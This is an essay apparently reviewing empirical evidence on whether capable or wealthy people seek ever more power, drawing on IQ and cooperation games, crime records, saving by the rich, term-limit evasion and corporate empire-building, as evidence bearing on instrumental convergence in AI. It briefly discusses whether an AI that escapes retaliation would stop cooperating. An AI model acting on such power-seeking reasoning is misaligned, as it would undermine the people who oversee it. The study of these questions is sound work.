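When two strangers play a cooperation game once and anonymously, neither can retaliate later, so a selfish player should always betray. If intelligence mainly helps people see their own interest, more intelligent players should betray more often in such games. Collins, in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, quotes a passage that goes further, suggesting that intelligence helps more with betrayal than with cooperation because betrayal requires trickery and deception.

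Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) tested trainee truck drivers in a one-shot trust game, in which the first player can send money to the second, who can send some back. Proto and colleagues report that trainees with higher IQs sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to a generous partner and less to a mean one, so they were responding to how their partner had treated them rather than being more generous to everyone. Sending more could reflect good judgement rather than kindness, because it is profitable if the other player is likely to return enough. Their behaviour as second players is harder to explain by self-interest, since nobody could reward or punish them afterwards.

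For *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs play several games for money. The 31 players (7%) who consistently kept everything for themselves had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish but seemed to act on impulse. The study shows that some able people take all they can when they have nothing to fear, but not that clever people usually do.

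While retaliation works, people who cooperate because it benefits them behave like people who cooperate because they care about others. The two groups can behave differently once they are strong enough that retaliation does them little harm. In the Warwick game, cooperation paid 48 and retaliation cut a betrayer's payoff from 50 to 25, so a self-interested player would cooperate if the chance of another round was at least 0.08. If retaliation cut the payoff only to 47, that chance would have to be at least two-thirds. If it cut the payoff only to 48, no chance below certainty would be enough. So evidence that able people cooperate in repeated games applies to an AI only if the AI would face comparable retaliation.

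In the Warwick experiments, Proto and colleagues also grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more than disagreeable ones in the first round, but the difference became small as people gained experience. Test scores had no detectable effect at first and a large one later. In this setting, then, able people had a better grasp of what cooperation was worth, or paid steadier attention to it, rather than having more goodwill.

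### Does ability matter more for groups?

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. Students at different universities also differ in wealth, subject and much else, so this pattern alone is weak evidence about ability. Proto and colleagues found a similar result when they grouped students at a single university by ability, which removed many of these differences.

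In *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, Jones argues from such findings that people with higher IQs are better at working out what game they are playing and at waiting for the rewards of cooperation. Their cooperation also benefits other people, so Jones claims in his book *Hive Mind* that a nation's average IQ matters much more than any one person's.

He and Joel Schneider tried to measure the difference in *IQ in the Production Function* (2010). One IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages for an individual, which is close to the figure Bastani and colleagues found for Swedish men. If national differences in IQ affected income only by raising each worker's productivity at this rate, they would explain about a sixth of the inequality in log income between countries. National income actually rises much more steeply with national scores. Jones attributes the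 remainder partly to cooperation, along with higher saving and better government.

The Warwick data contain a small version of this effect. Players in low-scoring sessions earned about 3 points less per round than players with the same test score in mixed sessions, so earnings depended partly on the other people in the session.

Applying the idea to nations is much more doubtful. Most national scores come from collections that the psychologist Richard Lynn and his colleagues assembled, often from small, unrepresentative samples. For some countries they had no test results and used scores from neighbouring ones instead. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and estimated an average of about 82, whereas Lynn had put it below 70. Rebecca Sear (2022) argues that the collections are too biased to use for comparing ability across countries.

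Better samples would not settle whether higher test scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Schooling, nutrition and health raise test scores, and rich countries can afford more of all three. A steep relation between national scores and income could exist largely because wealth improves scores, or because honest and stable government improves both.

The experiments support Jones's claim better than the national data do. If he is even partly right, correlations between a person's ability and their own income leave out the benefits that their ability brings to other people. Grace makes a related point with her Stone Age genius, who has no large society of capable people to draw on. In both arguments, the extra power comes from working with others rather than from controlling them against their will.

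### Ability and violent crime

Games played for small sums provide little evidence about serious harm. Crime records cover conduct with much higher stakes, but they include only the offences the authorities discovered.

The largest study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), matched the military cognitive test scores of about 700,000 men in Sweden, born between 1961 and 1975, to court records up to 2009. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for a violent crime. Adjusting for the family's social position in childhood changed the regression coefficient only from −0.19 to −0.18.

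The researchers then compared full brothers, and the coefficient fell to −0.10. Something brothers share, such as their parents' behaviour, neighbourhood or some of their genes, therefore seems to account for almost half of the relation. Even among brothers who grew up together, though, the less able one was more likely to have a conviction. As with brothers' incomes, this suggests that ability itself plays a part.

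People can have fewer convictions for violence without having less desire for power. Most assaults bring the attacker no money, office or lasting control, and many happen in anger. The relation between intelligence and violent convictions may mostly reflect self-control and foresight, which also helped high scorers in the repeated games. Able people also tend to have more to lose. A prison sentence can end a surgeon's career, for example, and a calculating person with a good salary might avoid violence for that reason alone.

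Researchers disagree about whether people with the lowest IQs offend the most. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ on Offending?*, used an American survey in which young people reported their own offences. Those with low or high IQs offended less than those in between. People with very low IQs might offend less because they have fewer opportunities or because others supervise them more closely. Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found a mostly linear relation among men born in Finland in 1987, with less crime at each higher level of ability. Both studies found that crime falls as ability rises in the upper part of the range.

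In James Oleson's *Criminal Genius* (2016), a high-IQ group reported somewhat more offending than a comparison group, contrary to what general surveys would suggest. Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and 756 others with an average of about 115, asking about 72 kinds of offence. He also interviewed 44 of the participants.

Most of his high-IQ participants belonged to a society that admits only people with extremely high scores. People who join such a society and volunteer to describe their crimes may differ from other very able people. The list of crimes also included minor offences as well as grave ones. The book is good evidence that very high intelligence does not prevent crime, but much weaker evidence that crime becomes more common at the top of the range. General surveys include too few people with IQs near 150 to rule out such an increase.

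### Do clever offenders escape detection?

Intelligent people could also have lower conviction rates because they are better at avoiding arrest, even if they commit just as many crimes. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this idea in *IQ and Delinquency* (1988), using a group of New Zealand adolescents followed since birth. Among those who admitted offences, they compared the ones known to the police with the ones who were not. The two groups had similar average IQs, both lower than the average for adolescents who had not offended. If avoiding detection explained the whole relation between IQ and crime, the undetected offenders should have scored about as high as the non-offenders.

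Higher intelligence may still give offenders some protection from arrest and prison. Kevin Beaver and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence Is Associated with Criminal Justice Processing*, found that American men with lower intelligence scores were more likely to have been arrested or imprisoned than men with higher scores who reported similar amounts of violence. The men with higher scores may plan better, deal with the police more skilfully or afford better lawyers. They may also underreport their violence more, in which case the comparison would understate how much punishment they escape.

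Repeat offenders find it hard to avoid conviction altogether. If each offence carried a 10% risk of conviction for less able offenders and a 5% risk for more able ones, about 65% of the less able and 40% of the more able would have at least one conviction after ten offences. Halving the risk per offence would reduce the share with a record by less than half. More able offenders' success in hiding their crimes could explain part of the relation between ability and convictions, but the self-reports from New Zealand make it unlikely to be the main cause, at least for ordinary adolescent offences.

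White-collar crime is a harder case. Fraud and embezzlement can bring large sums and control of organisations, so they are closer to power-seeking than a bar fight is. They also depend on opportunity. A warehouse worker, for example, cannot falsify the company's accounts. Able people hold more positions of trust, so they could commit more of these crimes even if they were no more dishonest than anyone else.

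Adrian Raine and colleagues (2012) compared 21 white-collar offenders with 21 people who had committed similar amounts of other crime. The white-collar offenders did better on tests of planning and mental flexibility. Because both groups were offenders, the study suggests which crimes able offenders commit, but does not show whether ability makes people more likely to offend.

Comparing offenders with honest people in similar jobs controls better for the opportunity to commit crime. Gerhard Blickle and colleagues (2006) compared 76 prisoners in Germany who had committed white-collar crimes with 150 managers. The prisoners were more narcissistic and pleasure-seeking and had less self-control, which suggests that they differed from other managers in character, although the study did not compare intelligence. Neither study could include undetected fraudsters. There may be many of them, because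 victims of fraud, unlike victims of assault, may never notice the crime.

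## Whether people who have wealth or power want more

Someone who seeks power only until they have enough is much less dangerous than someone who never stops. The conduct of people who already have money, status or high office might show where people stop, which test scores, questionnaires and crime records do not. If people can have enough, they should put less effort into getting more as their holdings grow. Economists have the best records on money, because they can compare what rich people receive with what they spend.

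### Why the rich save so much

*Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) compared saving rates across income groups in three American surveys. One survey followed the wealth of 728 working-age households from 1983 to 1989 and deliberately included many rich ones. The median household saved about 1% of its income a year in the poorest fifth by income, 24% in the richest fifth and 51% in the top 1%. The 51% figure comes from only 86 households, so it could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

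Economists since Milton Friedman have objected that comparing saving rates across income groups can mislead. People who have an unusually good year save much of the money for leaner years, and any high-income group includes some people who are only temporarily rich. Dynan and colleagues therefore also ranked households by signs of their long-run income, such as education, earnings years earlier or later, and the value of their cars. Saving rates still generally rose with income. When they used cars, however, the estimate for the top 1% fell to 36%, below the 51% they found for the top 5% as a whole, so it is unclear how saving changes at the very top.

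People also save for ordinary reasons, such as old age, illness and their children. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) argues that these reasons do not explain how much the richest Americans save. Carroll simulated households that face uncertain incomes and save only for their own future spending. Even very patient households built up far less wealth relative to their income than the richest 1% have. Retired people who want to spend all their money before they die can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Counting the value of their homes, households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in this form on average, but the richest 1% held only 10%. The richest also did not noticeably run down their fortunes in old age.

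Rich people do not seem to be saving mainly for their children. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest 1% said leaving an inheritance was their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Among wealthy old people, those without children were no more likely than those with children to say they spent more than their income. In tax records of people who died in 1982, those with and without children left almost the same amount on average.

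Carroll's alternative is that people get satisfaction from having wealth as well as from spending it. Suppose someone has lifetime wealth w, spends c and keeps w − c. In one version of his model, an extra unit of spending is worth 1/c² to them, and an extra unit of wealth kept is worth 1/(w − c + 1). They do best when the two are equal, which gives

c = (√(5 + 4w) − 1) / 2.

In the model, a person with w = 1 spends everything, a person with w = 5 spends 2 and keeps 60%, and a person with w = 100 spends about 9.6 and keeps about 90%. Everyone has the same preferences, and richer people keep a larger share only because extra spending loses its appeal faster than extra wealth does. So a saving rate that rises with wealth is no evidence that becoming rich makes people greedier.

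Carroll suggests that the satisfaction could come from love of money, pride in doing a job well, social status, power or plans for philanthropy, and argues that records of saving cannot distinguish between these sources. The financier James Stillman said that he and his peers had wanted power rather than money. Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away surplus money meant giving away control. Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised himself that he would retire once he had a certain amount, but then kept going.

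Carroll's list of motives looks a little like instrumental convergence, since a philanthropist and a man who loves control both have a reason to keep accumulating wealth. But if any of these motives would produce the same saving, we can't infer from a high saving rate that the saver wants power. Remarks by a few famous magnates also don't establish how common that desire is among the rich.

### Fortunes that grow by themselves

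A fortune can also grow without its owner saving any income, for example when shares they keep rise in price. The result can change completely depending on whether economists count such capital gains as saving.

Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, used tax records covering nearly everyone in Norway from 2005 to 2015. Among households with more than a little wealth, net saving (income minus spending, ignoring changes in asset prices) was about 7% of income at almost every level of wealth. Gross saving, which includes those changes, rose steeply with wealth and reached about 50% in the top 1%.

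They illustrate the difference with two people who each have an income of $100,000 and save $10,000 of it. One has no assets, and the other has $1 million in assets that gain 2% in value. The second person's wealth rises by $30,000 and their income, counting the gain, is $120,000, so their gross saving rate is 25% instead of 10%. The second person gained the extra $20,000 only by keeping their assets.

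Wealthy Norwegians did not sell assets to spend their gains when prices rose, a pattern Fagereng and colleagues call "saving by holding". They also did not buy more to make up their losses when prices fell in 2008 and 2009, though people striving to reach a certain level of wealth might have done so. An owner may choose not to sell in order to keep control of a company, but may also hold on out of inertia or prudence. If the price of a share rises while its dividend stays the same, its owner has no more income than before, and Fagereng and colleagues show that a household with quite standard preferences would then keep the share.

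People who have wealth can get more of it without seeking it, because the assets they already own can rise in value. This passive growth is poor evidence that the rich are striving for more. From 1995 to 2015, the total wealth of Norwegian households rose from about four times their income to about seven times. Fagereng and colleagues calculate that without capital gains the ratio would have stayed at about four. The rise would have been almost identical if every wealth group had saved the same share of its income.

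Their records are weakest for the very richest, who hold much of their wealth in private companies. Tax values for these companies are based on their accounts rather than on what a buyer would pay, so they miss some gains. An owner can also save by leaving profits in a company, which is a more active decision than keeping a house. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025) report in *Do the Rich Really Save More?* that Norwegian saving rates rise among the wealthiest few percent after a rough adjustment for saving by companies.

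Llanes and colleagues also challenge the Norwegian result with American data. They ranked households aged 48 to 62 by estimated lifetime earnings instead of wealth, and compared those earnings with the wealth the households had built up, including pensions. Ranking by wealth can understate how much the rich save, because it counts retired people who have stopped saving and young heirs who never started among the rich. It can also overstate their saving, because people who save a lot become wealthy by saving. The table shows how the results change when capital gains are left out.

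| Study and group | With capital gains | Without capital gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Saving as a share of income** | | |
| Dynan and colleagues, US 1984–89, middle fifth by income | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Dynan and colleagues, US 1984–89, top fifth by income | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| Fagereng and colleagues, Norway 2005–15, top 1% by wealth | About 50% | About 7% |
| **Wealth as a multiple of lifetime earnings** | | |
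| Llanes and colleagues, US 2022, 80th–90th percentile of earnings | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Llanes and colleagues, US 2022, top 2% of earnings | 1.01 | 0.71 |

In the United States, then, capital gains explain only part of the difference. Llanes and colleagues found a steep rise even when they ranked Americans by wealth, so ranking by earnings is not the whole reason. Their method removes only gains on assets that people still own, so profits from earlier sales may still count as saving. Norwegians also need to save less than Americans, because their state pays much of the cost of illness, education and old age.

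Rich Norwegians saved the same seven percent of their income as other people, which came to more money because their incomes were larger. They were still adding to their fortunes, so the flat rate is not a sign that they had as much wealth as they wanted.

### How much people say would be enough

To test whether people want unlimited wealth, Bain and Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). Participants chose from lottery prizes ranging from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same odds of winning.

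In every country, a minority of people chose the $100 billion. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Those who wanted the largest prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to care more about success, power and independence.

In this question, the largest prize required no extra effort and took nothing from anyone, so the usual reasons for not seeking more money did not apply. A person who cared about malaria could do far more about it with $100 billion than with $10 million, and could give away whatever was left. Most people still chose less. They may have thought only of their own comfort, or not wanted the attention and responsibility of a vast fortune. Either way, money's usefulness for so many goals did not lead them to want as much as possible. However, the choice was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if offered real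 money.

Very few of these people had ever owned $10 million, and people who do have it may no longer think it is enough. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires. Those with more than about $8 million or $10 million, depending on the sample, were only modestly happier than those with less. One of the researchers, Michael Norton, told *The Atlantic* that people at nearly every level of wealth say they would need two or three times as much money to be perfectly happy.

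If Norton is right, people's idea of enough rises with what they have. But asking how much more money someone would need invites them to name a larger sum, and a millionaire who does so may not intend to work for it. The survey also compares different people at one time, and those with $10 million may have wanted more than other people even before they had any money.

### Overearning and windfalls

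Researchers can deal with that last problem by making some people richer at random. In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues gave participants five minutes in which they could relax to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat what they had earned, and could not take leftovers home. Some participants, chosen at random, earned chocolates much faster than others.

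On average, the fast earners accumulated about 11 chocolates and ate about 4, roughly the number they had expected to eat. They had listened to about as much noise as the slow earners. Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", in which people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Participants accumulated less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about the consequences of earning more, or capped their earnings.

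These people had no use for the spare chocolates, so they were not accumulating them as a means to another goal. They seem to have kept earning them out of habit. If some rich people keep earning money for the same reason, their conduct is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. But a five-minute task with chocolates is not much like a career, and a businessman can always find some use for more money.

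*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish lottery winners with players who had had the same chance of winning. Winners' earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize per year, or about 11,000 kronor a year for someone who won a million. The drop began soon after the win, lasted for years, and was similar for men and women and across ages and levels of education.

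This is evidence of slight satiation. The winners did not work harder to gain more wealth, but most of them kept working. Work also provides company, routine and respect, so those who kept their jobs may not have been seeking more wealth. The study is still better evidence of how money affects people than any comparison of rich and poor, because chance decided who won. Its main limitation is that a prize gives the winner no authority over anyone, and people might respond differently to gaining power.

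### Status and high office

Status is closer to that kind of power, although a person can have a group's respect without any control over the group. *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) reports five studies with more than 6,000 people in total. People with higher status in their groups wanted high status more than those with lower status did. The same was true when the researchers assigned people to high or low status at random, so having status caused at least part of the difference.

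People with high status wanted it more partly because they were surer that they could gain or keep it. Thorstad argues that hardly anyone tries to rule the world partly because people don't expect to succeed. If that is right, some of the restraint we see in ordinary people reflects their weak position and could disappear as their prospects improve. However, the experiments measured only what people said they wanted, and status assigned by a researcher for part of an hour is very different from the status of someone with a career at the top.

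Term limits provide a test with much higher stakes. Many constitutions require a president to leave after one or two terms. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined presidents around the world who had reached their term limit since 2000. About a third tried to stay in power, and roughly two-thirds of those succeeded, so about two in nine of all the presidents who reached their limit stayed past it.

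Most of these leaders tried to amend the constitution, while others replaced it, asked a court to reinterpret it, postponed an election or installed a loyal successor whom they hoped to control. None simply ignored the constitution. A chosen successor may not stay loyal. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa supported his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, who won the presidency in 2017 and then held a referendum that restored term limits. The attempts that failed usually did so because of popular resistance, and less often because a court blocked them.

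The share of presidents who tried to stay in office is high, given that they had already held the most powerful job in their country for years. More probably wanted to stay, since a president who expects courts, voters or the army to resist may leave quietly. But some want power as a means to another end, much as Bostrom would predict, because they face prosecution when they leave office or believe that their successor will undo their work. Some also have the voters' support, so not every extension is domination.

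### The people who did not stop

Lists of billionaires and long-serving rulers make the desire for more look more common among the powerful than it is, because they leave out nearly everyone who felt they had enough. Someone who sold their company for $20 million and retired is not on a list of billionaires, and neither is an owner who never wanted the firm to grow. A president who left office after two terms is not on a list of people who ruled for 30 years.

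The resulting selection effect can be very large. Suppose 100,000 people each have $10 million, and everyone who tries to double their money succeeds. Ten percent of them never stop trying, and each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping before each doubling. After seven doublings, the 10,000 who never stop and about 700 of the others have $1.28 billion each. The people who never stop are now about 93% of the billionaires, compared with 10% of the original group, even though becoming richer did not change what anyone wanted.

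People who save heavily seem to be unusually common among the rich, though fortunes also depend on luck and inheritance. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* breaks down the wealth gap between the richest 0.1% of Norwegian households and the median household at ages 45 to 64. Higher saving rates account for 36% of the gap, inheritances for 31%, higher returns for 28% and earnings from work for only 5%. About a quarter of the richest households started with more debts than assets on average and became rich through high earnings and exceptional saving and returns. If people differ in how much they enjoy owning wealth, as the model in *Utility from Accumulation* assumes, those who enjoy it most will save more and become more common among the rich.

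Selection can also distort estimates of how much the rich save. Some economists compare the total wealth of the top group in one year with that of the top group in a later year, but some households enter the group and others leave it between those years. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, finds that ignoring this movement exaggerates the differences in saving rates between rich and poor. Even when he tracks it, he finds that capital gains dominate saving among the wealthy, as they do in Norway.

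Lotteries and experiments with random assignment avoid the selection problem. Heirs are a rougher substitute. In the Norwegian data, the wealthiest heirs saved more and earned better returns than most people, but by smaller margins than those who had made their own fortunes. These heirs are still a selected group, since those who spent their inheritance have dropped out of the top 0.1%.

Studies of term limits partly avoid selection bias because they include presidents who left when their terms ended. However, every president in these studies had wanted office enough to win it, usually more than once. The studies can show how often presidents want to stay, but not whether being president increased that desire.

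One way to test whether having power makes people want more is to compare candidates who barely won an election with those who barely lost. The two groups should have wanted office about equally, because only a few votes decided who got it. David Lee (2008) made this comparison for the US House of Representatives and found that narrow winners were much more likely than narrow losers to run in the next election. Holding office therefore leads people to seek it again. But sitting members may run again because they have a better chance of winning than defeated challengers, even if they want the job no more than before.

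## What firms do with spare cash and weak oversight

Managers of a company with more cash than it needs have both money to spend and authority over other people, whereas lottery winners gain only money. The company's cash belongs to shareholders, who would often rather have it back. Economists have studied what managers do in this position, mainly to find out how common empire-building (enlarging a firm beyond the size that serves its owners) is.

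### Why managers might want a bigger firm

In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that managers try to maximise sales revenue, as long as profits stay high enough to keep shareholders content. Growing past the most profitable size can cost the owners little. Suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is (80 − Q)Q, which peaks at 1,600 when the firm makes 40 units. Revenue is (100 − Q)Q, which peaks at 50 units, where profit is 1,500. A manager who cares only about revenue therefore makes 25% more units, and the owners lose about 6% of their profit.

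Robin Marris (1964) assumed instead that managers want their firm to grow quickly. In his model, the threat of a takeover limits them, because wasteful growth lowers the share price until an outsider can buy the company cheaply and dismiss its managers.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that the conflict between managers and shareholders is worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, given what shareholders could earn elsewhere. If a firm has $100 million and good projects for only $30 million, its free cash flow is $70 million. Suppose shareholders can earn 10% a year elsewhere, but the managers spend the $70 million on a business that will earn 5% a year forever. Its profits of $3.5 million a year are worth only $35 million to shareholders,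 so they lose half the money, while the managers get a larger company to run.

Jensen gave several reasons why managers would want to keep spare cash and use it to expand the firm. Growth gives them control of more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and new departments create posts into which they can promote people. Managers who keep cash also don't have to raise money from investors, who would inspect their plans. Jensen cites Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of 12 large American companies, which concluded that managers were maximising "corporate wealth", the purchasing power available to management, rather than the value of the firm. Corporate wealth in this sense is close to power, if power is defined as resources useful for many goals.

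In Jensen's theory, debt and the threat of takeover both act as checks on managers. A company can cut its dividend, but lenders can take it to court if it doesn't pay interest, so borrowing money and handing it to shareholders commits the company to paying out future cash.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. The ten largest oil companies together had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring although, by the estimates he cites, they found less than a dollar's worth of oil for each dollar they spent, and in some cases less than 60 cents' worth. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Exxon bought the office equipment maker Vydec. Takeovers and the threat of them later forced several companies to cut spending and return cash to shareholders. The example fits the theory, but oil managers may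 also have sincerely expected prices to keep rising.

### Windfalls and acquisitions

To test Jensen's theory, researchers need firms that received cash for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, studied 11 such firms, chosen from 110 that had won or lost legal awards in the 1980s. Each of the 11 had won a large sum over a matter that no longer affected its business, such as a discontinued product. The stock market valued the median firm at about half the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors saw few good uses for more money there.

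Over the next few years, the median firm spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC Resources, a former uranium producer, went into pilot training and turbine repair. The median firm did not raise its dividend, and it borrowed more. It gave its top three executives extra cash equal to 16% of the award. After three years, it was worth $31 million less than it would have been if it had put its investment money into an account earning 10%.

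Some firms did buy back shares, but mostly from large shareholders who could have challenged the managers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that managers wanted above all to keep their firms alive and independent, with themselves in charge. Buying other businesses helped them do this, because raiders find a firm with a lot of cash more attractive than one with awkward subsidiaries. The managers' motive resembles the self-preservation in Bostrom's list more than a desire for size.

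The sample is tiny, and most of the firms were doing badly before they won. Jarrad Harford (1999) used a much larger sample of American companies and estimated how much cash each would normally hold. Firms with far more than that were more likely to attempt acquisitions, especially outside their own industry. When they announced a bid, their shareholders lost about seven cents for every dollar of excess cash, and the merged firms' operating performance later declined. But these firms had chosen to build up their cash, so those already inclined to make acquisitions may have been saving for one.

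Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz (2005) measured how share prices reacted to American acquisitions. Shareholders of the buying firms lost $240 billion around announcements made from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with $7 billion in the whole of the 1980s. Fewer than 100 deals, each of which lost them $1 billion or more, accounted for the entire 1998 to 2001 loss, and without those deals shareholders would have gained. The buyers in these deals had extremely high share prices, so their managers could pay with shares instead of spare cash.

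A losing acquisition does not prove that a manager wanted power. Richard Roll suggested in 1986 that many buyers are overconfident and pay too much for a company they expect to improve. The share price would fall whether the motive was power or overconfidence. The payments to executives and the buyouts of rival shareholders in the lawsuit study are harder to explain as honest mistakes.

### Managers who prefer a quiet life

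Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) point out in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* that a study of acquisitions will include too many empire-builders, because managers who don't want to expand make fewer acquisitions. They instead studied what managers of ordinary firms did when the threat of a takeover weakened.

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder to finance, by delaying mergers and asset sales for three to five years after a raider bought a large stake. The laws applied to firms registered in a state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm registered in Delaware and the other by a firm registered in California. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware firm gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988.

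The data come from census records of American factories from 1976 to 1995. The table shows how protected firms changed relative to others, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plants closed or sold each year (average 9%) | −2.5 points | −3.1 to −1.9 |
| Share of plants newly built or bought each year (average 6%) | −1.9 points | −2.7 to −1.1 |
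| Number of plants per firm | −0.7% | −4% to +2% |
| Employees per firm | −0.8% | −4% to +3% |
| Production workers' hourly wages | +1.3% | +0.3% to +2.3% |
| White-collar wages in head offices and similar sites | +4% | +1% to +7% |
| White-collar staff per office | +9% | 0% to +19% |

Managers with more freedom closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. Their firms did not grow, and productivity and profitability fell. The only sign of empire-building was a larger and better-paid office staff. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that many managers prefer a quiet life, avoiding layoffs, difficult new projects and quarrels with staff.

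If these results are right, they count against the idea that people with power generally use any extra freedom to get more power. The protected managers already controlled large organisations, and any wish to expand them should have shown most clearly when shareholders had less control. But managers who avoid conflict for a quiet life are probably also more likely to keep their jobs, and with them their power.

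### Did the laws protect anyone?

Lawyers have long doubted that these laws made much difference. Companies already had a stronger defence, the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares cheaply, shrinking the raider's stake. A board can adopt one within a day, and Delaware's courts approved them in 1985. Catan and Kahan (2014) argue in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* that the laws therefore did not materially improve a firm's ability to resist a hostile bid.

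Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, raise related objections. The effect of a law on a firm depended on the state's other takeover laws, the firm's own defences and recent court decisions. Some firms had also lobbied for their own protection, and in Arizona executives of the bus company Greyhound more or less wrote the law. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors, the results of many earlier studies changed substantially, but they still found some effects and do not accept that all the earlier results are spurious.

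Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, also questions the statistical method. Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that already had protection. If the earlier group is still cutting back on new factories each year because of its own law, the newly protected firms will appear to be building more by comparison, even if their law has had no effect yet. When Baker reanalysed company accounts with methods that avoid this problem, he found little evidence of any consistent effect on firms. He kept that conclusion in a revised version later that year, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*.

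Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether changes began before the laws. Plant closures and wages showed no clear change in the preceding year, but protected firms had opened or bought an unusually large number of plants that year. Part of the later fall in openings and purchases could therefore be a return to normal.

If the laws hardly protected managers, the study cannot show what managers do with more freedom. That would remove good evidence that managers prefer a quiet life, without adding any evidence that they build empires. The windfall study of 11 firms would not be affected.

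Checks on managers may also have changed since the 1980s. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American companies more efficient. Firms that mainly return cash to investors now dominate the American stock market by value and by earnings, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*. Managers who pay out most of their spare cash may still want to keep it, but pay it out because their bonuses are in shares or because investors would replace them if they didn't.

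### Do more capable firms expand more?

None of these studies compares more capable firms with less capable ones. If anything, the lawsuit winners were incapable firms that expanded anyway. A company's capability also depends on more than its chief executive's intelligence, although larger Swedish companies had chief executives with higher test scores.

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) measured capability more directly in 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned factory managers and scored 18 practices, such as how the firm tracked output, set targets and dealt with poor performers. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing. Higher-scoring firms were more productive and profitable, increased sales faster and were more likely to survive.

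Growing firms can afford better managers, so success might cause good management rather than result from it. To test this, Bloom and other colleagues ran an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms and published it in 2013. Consultants spent months improving management at randomly chosen factories and gave the others only a short diagnosis. Productivity at the first group of factories rose by 17% in a year, and within three years their owners had opened more factories.

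The number of firms is small, but this is some of the best evidence that making an agent more capable causes it to expand. The owners' goals may not have changed, since a better-run factory earns more, which makes opening another worthwhile. Bostrom's thesis also predicts expansion without a change in goals. However, the owners expanded by selling cloth to willing buyers, so their success is weak evidence about domination.

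Many business owners do not want to expand. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley (2011) studied small American firms, most of which are ordinary businesses such as restaurants, shops, plumbers and dental practices. In a survey of people starting a business, only about a quarter wanted it to become as large as possible. The others preferred a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. More than half gave reasons other than money for starting the business, such as flexible hours or being their own boss.

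Some of these founders may have had modest goals because they didn't expect to succeed. A plumber who could run 500 branches without extra work might gladly accept them. But a larger firm can make it harder to be one's own boss, since the owner must answer to lenders, investors and staff. For an owner who most wanted that independence, more resources would help in some ways but also interfere with that goal.

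### Growth without a motive

Large companies can be common even if few people want to build them. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition selects profitable firms whatever their managers intended. Firms that happen to use good methods survive, and others copy them. If profitable firms also reinvest their earnings, the economy will fill with firms that grow, and an observer could wrongly conclude that everyone who runs a firm wants it to expand. Hurst and Pugsley's survey suggests that this conclusion could be far wrong, because founders of small firms greatly outnumber founders of very large ones.

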